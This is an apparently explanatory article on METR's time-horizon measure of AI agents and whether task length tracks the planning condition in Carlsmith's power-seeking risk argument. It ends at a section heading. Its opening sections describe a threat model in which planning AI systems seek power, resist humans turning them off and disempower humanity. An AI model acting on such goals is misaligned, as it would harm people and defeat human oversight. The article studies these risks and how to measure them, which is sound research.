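# Task length as a measure of planning ability in AI agents

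## The planning condition in the power-seeking argument

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools such as a command line or a web browser, reading the result of each step before taking the next. Since 2025, many researchers have described how capable agents are by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, brought this measure into wide use and publishes the best-known chart of it. According to METR, the task length agents can handle has doubled every few months.

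The chart is now part of a debate about catastrophic risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a well-known version of the argument that AI could permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. The argument concerns systems that make plans and carry them out. An agent that finishes a day's work for an engineer seems to be such a system. If it is, growth in task length tracks growth in something the argument depends on. Whether it does depends on what Carlsmith means by planning and what METR means by length.

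### The argument and its six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its central idea is that power is useful for almost any purpose. By power he means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. An agent that plans well and understands its situation therefore has a reason to gain and keep power, even if nobody gave it power as a goal. He contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A planning system with the wrong objective would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

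He divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and assesses each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it and still look attractive to deploy.
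4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, with total damage of, say, more than a trillion dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the original estimate subjective and highly unstable. He put the first premise alone at about 65%.

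Premise 1 introduces the planning condition, and every later premise is about the systems described there. Carlsmith grants that a system that does not plan could still do a great deal of harm, but he expects people to notice and contain such harm more easily, because the system would not act to protect any power it had.

Carlsmith defines his three properties separately. A system has advanced capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is a lower bar than human-level ability at everything. A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether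 the system could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises and adds here the precondition that some systems will know that they are AIs and will be able to tell training from actual use.

### What counts as planning

The remaining property is the planning condition. On Carlsmith's definition, a system engages in agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of ...", and does so "on the basis of models of the world". His main examples come from ordinary human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. In each case, the person has a picture of which actions lead to which outcomes and uses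 it to choose actions whose outcomes rate well by some set of criteria. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove does not qualify, since it is closer to a reflex.

The resemblance to human thought can be loose. Carlsmith puts no constraint on the algorithm inside the system or on how it represents the world. It is enough that the system comes close enough to the two-part description for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. He also leaves out much that readers tend to assume:

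- The objective need not be a formula inside the system, and the system need not maximise anything.
- Its objectives need not be long-term, simple or constant. A system may plan only once someone gives it a task, and only in some circumstances.
- It need not learn after training or modify itself.
- It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans.
- Nobody need be able to tell easily whether it is planning.

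Several game-playing programs are therefore planners on this definition, including AlphaGo, which plays Go, and MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, however, because its model of the world covers only the board. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill are not planners, although each tends towards a certain outcome.

Two of Carlsmith's borderline cases bear on task length. AlphaStar carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of the strategy game StarCraft, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close enough to representing long-term consequences and acting on them. The other is a language model that writes an excellent business plan because the prompt calls for one. Writing a plan is not enough under his definition, because the system must produce its output in order to promote an objective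 of its own.

Carlsmith lists muddiness about such abstractions among his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead.

### Abilities that a test could look for

The definition describes a kind of cognition, but tests of an agent mostly record behaviour, so researchers need a way to connect the two. They look for four abilities that are close to the definition or to what the later premises need: choosing steps that depend on earlier steps, revising after a failure, keeping to an objective over a long course of action, and acting in settings where other people respond.

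The steps of a plan depend on one another, unlike separate errands. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, makes the same distinction for tasks. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

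Revision matters because a model of the world is sometimes wrong. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the chart, Kwa, West and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and sorted them by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and 2 of the o1 failures. The samples are small, and o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Still, the comparison shows that researchers can directly observe an agent's ability to revise by reading what it did.

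A system could meet the bare definition by planning a single move, but the later premises require it to keep to an objective. A system that loses track of its aim after an hour is unlikely to gain power and hold on to it. In the same set of failures, Kwa and colleagues attributed 16 of the 32 o1 attempts to giving up too early, compared with 8 of 31 for GPT-4. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that workplace goals may change during a project and that it may be unclear at the outset what needs doing. An agent in a workplace therefore has to keep track of the purpose while its instructions change.

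The last ability is needed because the argument is about power over humans, who object, ask questions, change their minds and make their own plans. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to METR's own statement that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents, and that having to cooperate or compete with them would probably make the tasks harder.

Other tests involve a party who responds. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), a persuader, either a person or the model o1-preview, has several turns of conversation to get a rational listener to choose one of three proposals. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can plan actions, beyond talk, that give another party a particular belief. The experimenters increased the planning required by adding goals, each of which takes further steps.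 In the false-belief condition, each added goal multiplied the odds of success for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 0.41, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 29%. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined similarly. The experiment measures difficulty by the number of steps a goal requires, not by working time.

### Agents, scaffolds and the length of a task

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which researchers call a scaffold or harness, turns it into an agent. According to *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, the scaffold runs the loop of steps, gives the model tools, organises the conversation and decides when the agent has finished. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt. It attributes much of the recent gain in agents' abilities to training that rewards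 models for verifiably correct results, which improves their multi-step planning and tool use.

The scaffold may do some of an agent's planning. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as standing between the model and its environment and structuring the model's reasoning and planning. Claude Code and OpenCode, two programming scaffolds that *DCAS* compares, are designed to have the agent write a structured plan before it changes any code. Another, mini-swe-agent, has about a hundred lines of code and no planning stage. Carlsmith's definition can accommodate planning by the scaffold, since it allows a planner to consist of parts that do not plan, but a test result then applies to the model and scaffold together.

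Researchers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times people on the tasks and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. It uses the curve to estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human-expert time, at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers, gives the example that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning that METR expects the model to complete about half of the tasks that take an expert that long.

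Suppose a shop owner hands a freelance bookkeeper a year of sales records from three branches, each in a different layout, and asks for one combined table and an explanation of why the total disagrees with the bank statement. If the bookkeeper, who has never seen the records before, needs two hours, this is a two-hour task, even if an agent does it in ten minutes. METR stresses this point because readers often mistake a time horizon for the time an agent can run on its own, when agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the records might need much less time.

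### Three inferences from task length to planning

The time horizon is appealing partly because it puts very different tasks on one scale. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay, describes METR's hope as an "omnibenchmark", a way to compare almost any model on almost any task in units of human time. METR's estimates start at seconds for the earliest models and had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned then that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such capabilities as harder to measure. People interested in planning draw three kinds of conclusion from these estimates.

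The argument that a long horizon shows planning is that long tasks contain surprises, so an agent that finishes one must have kept choosing steps with the end in view. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Adaptation to mistakes is also one of the four abilities above.

Some might argue that a short horizon shows that planning is absent. On this view, a system that cannot get through a week of ordinary work is not the kind of system premise 1 describes, so the argument does not yet apply to anything that exists. They might cite evidence like that in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Naam is attacking forecasts of imminent superintelligence, though readers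 may draw the conclusion about planning themselves.

The chart's most public use is to forecast when planning will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Witkin reports. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that many readers took the 2025 study to confirm that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. Turning the trend into a date requires choosing a task length that counts as arrival. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, and their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They chose a month because an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people given that long for the same task would be able to found companies and make scientific discoveries, and because a new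 employee needs about a month to learn enough about a workplace to become useful there. They add that a one-month horizon on software tasks would fall short of that general ability, although past correlations between fields suggest that such a system might be broadly capable.

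## How timed human work becomes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues' forecast is for a horizon of one month of working time. METR measures horizons in the working time of people it hired, so the forecast depends on who those people are, and most of the dispute over the chart is about them.

### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for the 2025 study (TH1). Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection whose tasks take a person from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The other 66 were new single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues needed tasks this short to measure models from before 2023.

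One three-second task is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. One eight-hour task is to write parts of a program for a graphics processor so that it tests trades on past data 30 times faster.

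The tasks change in kind as they get longer. According to Kwa and colleagues, tasks under a minute test knowledge, and a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project. A task worth paying for on its own would take at least about an hour, and an eight-hour task is a valuable software project. This limits what the chart can show about planning, since recognising a shell script, for example, doesn't require a plan. In the first years of the chart, when the best models had horizons of a few seconds, growth in the horizon was mostly growth in knowledge, so only the later years can provide evidence about planning.

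METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (TH1.1) in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or changed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get credit without doing the work. It also revised the human time for 26 of the 53 changed tasks.

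### Timing people

METR calls the people it times baseliners. According to Kwa and colleagues, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The study uses more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A baseliner gets the same written instructions as the agent, and the same program scores both.

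A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. The geometric mean of three times, for example, is the cube root of their product. Someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long cancel out, so one very slow person raises the geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average.

METR counts only successful attempts when it measures how long a task takes people. On the very short tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, skilled people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so the measured times for those tasks leave out almost half of the attempts.

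METR has no usable human times for some tasks, so it relies on estimates. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks in the 2025 suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the enlarged suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, because METR could not get valid measurements or too few people succeeded. It also reports that people usually make about four attempts per task. Since people fail long tasks more often, the estimates are probably most common among the long tasks, which determine the horizons of recent models.

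### Running the agents and fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. A program scored every run, and the researchers converted each score to a pass or a fail. For an HCAST task, the pass mark is the target score that the human baseliners were trying to reach. For an RE-Bench task, it is the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

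Agents pass fewer tasks as the human time rises. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent passes it. The fit estimates h, the 50% horizon, and b, the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted chance is one half for any b. If b is large, the agent passes nearly all tasks shorter than h and almost none longer, while if b is small, its success rate falls gradually over a wide range of lengths.

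The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h. Each time the human time doubles, the agent's odds of success (its chance of passing divided by its chance of failing) fall by the same factor, 2^b. So the formula assumes that going from ten minutes to twenty makes a task harder by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

The fit selects the h and b that make the recorded passes and fails most probable. HCAST tasks come in families that share a basic structure, and a large family could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four separate tasks. They then plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

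### An example with five tasks

Suppose a tester has five programming tasks. Four engineers try the third, merging two customer lists that use different formats. Three of them succeed, in 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. The geometric mean of their times, which is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, is 60 minutes, so this is a one-hour task. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes. The fourth engineer gives up after three hours, so the tester leaves out her time, following METR's rule. The tester times the other four tasks in the same way, then runs an agent eight times on each of the five.

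| Task | Human time | Passes in 8 runs | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the dates in a sales report | 15 minutes | 8 | 88% |
| Find out why a web form rejects valid addresses | 30 minutes | 3 | 73% |
| Merge two customer lists | 1 hour | 6 | 50% |
| Write an importer for a supplier's price file | 2 hours | 3 | 27% |
| Make a slow nightly report run four times faster | 4 hours | 0 | 12% |

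The best-fitting curve has h = 1 hour and b ≈ 1.46, so the tester reports a 50% horizon of one hour. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes. The agent did worse on the web form than on the customer lists, although the form takes a person half as long. The curve passes between such results because it describes how success declines across a set of tasks, and it predicts the result on any single task poorly.

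Agents' results are more all-or-nothing than METR's fitted curve predicts. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each run were an independent draw from the curve, an agent would pass every run or fail every run on a task in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. On most one-hour tasks, an agent with a one-hour horizon will either pass every time or fail every time. Something other than human time must distinguish the tasks it passes from those it fails.

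Kwa and colleagues found that different models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between any two models. So if METR happens to choose one-hour tasks that are easy for AI, the horizons of all the models rise together. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon on it. They put error bars on the horizons by recalculating them on 10,000 random resamplings of the task families, tasks and runs.

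The choice of curve has begun to matter more as the best models pass most of the suite. When a model fails only a few tasks, its 50% point falls at task lengths where the suite has few tasks, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fitting that discourages extreme curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) had already written that a more flexible curve would be better, but it kept the two-number formula partly because people can easily understand it.

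Fitting the trend over time requires a separate choice of growth model. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible models to the TH1.1 data. They fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. This weakens any forecast of when AI agents will be able to complete month-long tasks. Moss thinks METR's procedure is broadly right, but he argues that its 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

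### Newcomers' time and employees' time

A baseliner, like a freelancer, lacks an employee's knowledge of the code, the tools and the reasons behind past decisions. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this on a small set of tasks from METR's own codebase, comparing METR's engineers with outside contractors who had fixed the same kinds of issue. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the engineers, who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take one of the engineers between 17 minutes and an hour.

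METR's researchers accept that their times probably overstate how long an expert at work would need. The HCAST paper, as quoted by Witkin, states that baseliners had "little to no outside context or prior experience on the tasks", and that some tasks matched their expertise only loosely. Both may have made them slower than professionals usually are. Naam, who otherwise criticizes the chart, credits METR with understanding that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

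There is still a case for using newcomers' times. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the internal tasks than the maintainers' times would have predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted. An agent in a test also starts without context, so it makes sense that its success tracks how long a person in the same position takes. But readers are mistaken if they take a five-hour horizon to mean that the agent can do five hours of work by an employee who already has that context.

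Part of the extra time also has little to do with solving the problem. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts, and Witkin reports that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Over the whole set, they spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port. Language models read quickly and recall a great deal of technical detail. An agent that completes these tasks gets credit for the minutes people spent reading and remembering, so its horizon can grow with no improvement in its planning.

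### Witkin's objections

Witkin thinks the human times are too poor for the chart to mean much. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff, and each attempted about four tasks. The 2025 study therefore has times from only around three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few engineers, all drawn from one social circle, to how long "humans" take.

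He also objects to how METR paid its baseliners. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they earned more by taking longer. Everyone who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also received the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

Witkin concludes that the pay scheme paid the average baseliner to go slowly, but the incentive seems weaker than he implies. For an engineer earning $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, the bonus for being fastest is $320. With four people attempting the task, an average engineer has about a one-in-four chance of getting the bonus, so it is worth about $80 to them. An extra hour on the task also earns $80. Slowing down by much more than an hour would therefore earn them more, but this would only benefit someone with no other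 use for the time. Witkin is right that the scheme could have lengthened the times, though nobody has measured by how much.

Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers in training. About 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 study, Witkin could identify 35. He found that eleven of these consist of tasks with public solutions and another ten consist of tasks that are themselves public. This matters for measuring planning because an agent that remembers a solution does not have to work out the steps. The tasks that METR added in January 2026 came from the same collection.

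Many readers replied to Witkin that errors in the human times only move the trend line up or down, without changing its slope. This is true if the errors are uniform. If every human time is too long by a factor of five, the fitted horizons are too long by the same factor, and the doubling time is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues make the same point, writing that the trend would still matter if their measurements were off by a factor of ten.

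Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. Experts may be hardly any faster than baseliners on very short tasks but much faster on long ones. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes for what METR records as a one-hour task, and two hours for what it records as a 16-hour task. If the best horizon rises from one hour to 16, METR counts four doublings. Using the expert's times, the horizon rises from 30 minutes to two hours, or two doublings, so the doubling time is twice as long as METR reports.

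Witkin's argument is sound as an account of what could happen, but the available evidence mostly points to an error in the opposite direction. Reading the instructions takes up a large share of the time on short tasks and presumably a much smaller share on long ones, so leaving it out would shorten the short tasks most and make growth look faster. Kwa and colleagues also found that the trend differed when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of actual bug reports from open-source projects. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of 2024. They suggest this is because the estimates fall short of contractors' times mainly on the easiest tasks. If so, timing the tasks for someone who knows the code made progress look twice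 as fast. Witkin is right that uneven errors can distort the trend by a large factor, but he has no data showing that they make progress look faster than it is.

Witkin concludes that the chart should not change anyone's mind at all. In the comments on his essay in the publication Transformer, a reader objected that the chart clearly contains some signal, and asked him to predict what a better sample of engineers would show. Witkin held to his conclusion because he thought there was too much noise to make out the details. He granted that the chart is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, but thought everybody already knew that. Similar trends on other benchmarks did not persuade him either, since many of their human times are annotators' guesses and AI companies train their models hard on all of them.

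Making no update at all goes too far, because the human times predict which tasks AI agents fail, and they would not if they were mostly noise. In Kwa and colleagues' regression, the logarithm of the human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Witkin's objections are much stronger against the phrase "tasks that take humans five hours" than against the ranking of tasks or of models.

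### Counting failures and uncertainty in the human times

Witkin also pointed out that METR calculates its error bars as if the human times were exact. He expected realistic intervals for those times to be enormous, and thought that nobody could calculate them properly from such a sample. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in each human time through to the horizons and the doubling times. The re-analysis allows for the small number of attempts behind each time, failed attempts, and tasks where no person succeeded.

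The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the error bars on the horizons widened by 14%. These changes are much smaller than Witkin's argument would suggest. A horizon is estimated from many tasks, so a time that is too long on one task tends to offset a time that is too short on another.

Errors in the human times do not cancel out if they all run in the same direction. ErnestScribbler finds that if every human time were too long, or every one too short, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be a little over two hours, or more than eleven. METR's sample of engineers could well be fast or slow as a group, so this range is a better guide to the uncertainty about a single horizon than the 14%.

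Taking the failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%. In the five-task example, the engineer who gave up after three hours showed that merging the lists can take at least that long, but METR's rule ignores her. If she had succeeded at the moment she gave up, the geometric mean of the four times would rise to 79 minutes, and an agent that passed the task would get credit for a longer one. This correction makes METR's horizons look too short, but the comparison with maintainers makes them look too long, by a much larger factor.

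ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers took on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If they did, METR's times for those tasks are shorter than a typical baseliner would need. The horizons of the best recent models would then be too low compared with those of earlier models, and the real doubling time would be shorter than reported. The re-analysis is a forum post, and its author says AI wrote practically all of the code, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures.

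*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human failures to define a different horizon, the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than the human baseliners. This replaces a fixed success rate such as 50%. The new horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives little weight to the baseliners' success rates because it offered them poor incentives to finish long tasks.

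METR's caution seems right. If people abandoned long tasks because the pay was not worth the trouble, a model can beat them on those tasks just by continuing. The new measure also grows quickly because it is the point where the model's curve crosses the human curve. When the two curves are close together, a small improvement in the model can move that point a long way.

### Human minutes and difficulty for an AI

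METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. That might not hold even if METR had timed people perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, using item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each exam question and the ability of each candidate from the same answers. Their model gives each task a difficulty and each AI an ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. A task's difficulty may rise with its human time along any smooth curve that never falls.

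The curve relating human time to difficulty for AIs is close to a straight line over most of the range when human time is on a logarithmic scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, it is nearly flat, so tasks that took people half an hour were barely harder for AIs than tasks that took two minutes. An AI whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. An AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have only slightly different chances of success on a task of any given length.

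METR's formula cannot represent a flat stretch like this one. Suppose the agent in the five-task example had passed 8, 4, 4, 4 and 0 runs, doing equally well on tasks of half an hour, one hour and two hours. The fitted curve would still be identical to the earlier one, with a horizon of one hour. The fit uses only the total number of passes and how heavily they are concentrated in the short tasks, and both are the same as before.

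To check whether their curve was a real improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted their models on four of the groups, predicted the results in the remaining one, and repeated this for each group. On all twelve of their measures of accuracy, both models predicted better than a version of METR's formula that gives all AIs the same steepness. That version had itself beaten METR's standard formula on eleven of the twelve. The gain is concentrated in six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, all the methods give nearly the same horizons.

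The flat stretch therefore matters mostly for reading the chart's history around the time of GPT-4. If 30-minute tasks demanded much more planning than two-minute tasks, and planning was what the AIs lacked, the longer tasks should have been clearly harder for them. They weren't, so either the extra minutes involved little extra planning, or planning was not the main obstacle for AIs on tasks of this size. One possible reason is that, in the recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks, people spent much of their time reading instructions and working out how to submit.

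Nguyen and Fithian also find that the horizons have grown exponentially, and their method does not assume this growth because it does not use release dates. When they rescaled each AI's estimated ability to fit on the same chart, it followed METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able AIs are at this set of software tasks, while its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable. But a single score for general ability does not separate improvements in planning from improvements in knowledge, accuracy or tool use.

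Their analysis assumes that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well, both of which Witkin disputes. It also covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line found so far should continue for longer tasks, and the curve could flatten or steepen. The one-month tasks in Kwa and colleagues' forecast are more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite.

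## Measured horizons and doubling times, 2019 to 2026

Any forecast of when AI agents will complete month-long tasks extrapolates a trend that begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), a news report on METR's first study, says that GPT-2 solved no task that took a person more than a minute. By November 2026, the press was reporting that the best models could finish a week's work. METR's estimates for the years in between come from three successive task suites, and METR has revised many of those estimates.

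### Horizons by model

The table gives 50% horizons, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for both suites up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 comparison.

| Model | Released | 2025 suite (TH1) | Later suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | under 1 minute | no new estimate |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
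| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 minutes (44–144) | 101 minutes (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
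| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | no estimate | about 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | no estimate | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no estimate | about a working week, on the November 2026 suite (TH2) |

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the 2025 suite. It left out some because companies had withdrawn them, some because they had been well behind the best models of their time, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

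METR made the January estimates before it corrected its fitting penalty in March 2026, so its current values for recent models are up to 20% lower. The correction seems to have lowered the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to the chart on 20 February. The newsletter Natural20 gave the model's horizon as 14.5 hours, with an upper limit of 98 hours. By April, Lee was giving 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66.

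Neighbouring models in the table are hard to tell apart. GPT-5's estimate lies inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, and vice versa. Growth over several years is much larger than the error. The lower limit for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is more than 40 times the upper limit for the first GPT-4.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In the 2025 study, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's later estimates of the doubling time depend on which years it includes and which task suite it uses.

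| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two suites agree in the top row partly because METR used the same 2025 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both. A difference of a few dozen days in doubling time greatly changes how much a horizon grows in a year. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at 131 days and about seventeenfold at 89 days.

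Growth looks faster on the enlarged suite because METR's estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose. The first GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 877 days later. On the 2025 suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes between those releases, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the enlarged suite, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. Only the tasks and the software that ran them differ between the two calculations.

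When METR moved to the enlarged task suite, it also replaced Vivaria, its own program for running tests, with Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. It checked the effect of this switch separately. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while o3 had 94 under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran under both programs had nearly the same horizons under each. METR therefore attributes most of the change in measured horizons to the tasks and to chance differences between runs.

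The new doubling times fall within the confidence intervals of the old ones, but this is weak evidence that the two estimates agree. METR points out that its intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. Replacing a minority of the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR explains that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so the additions probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Estimates of how fast AI is improving therefore depend on which tasks are chosen, even when every run and every human time is accurate.

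Both suites show faster growth after 2024 than over the whole period, but the evidence for the exact rate is limited. METR counts only 11 models on the enlarged suite as the best of their time, and some of those date from 2023.

### Too few long tasks

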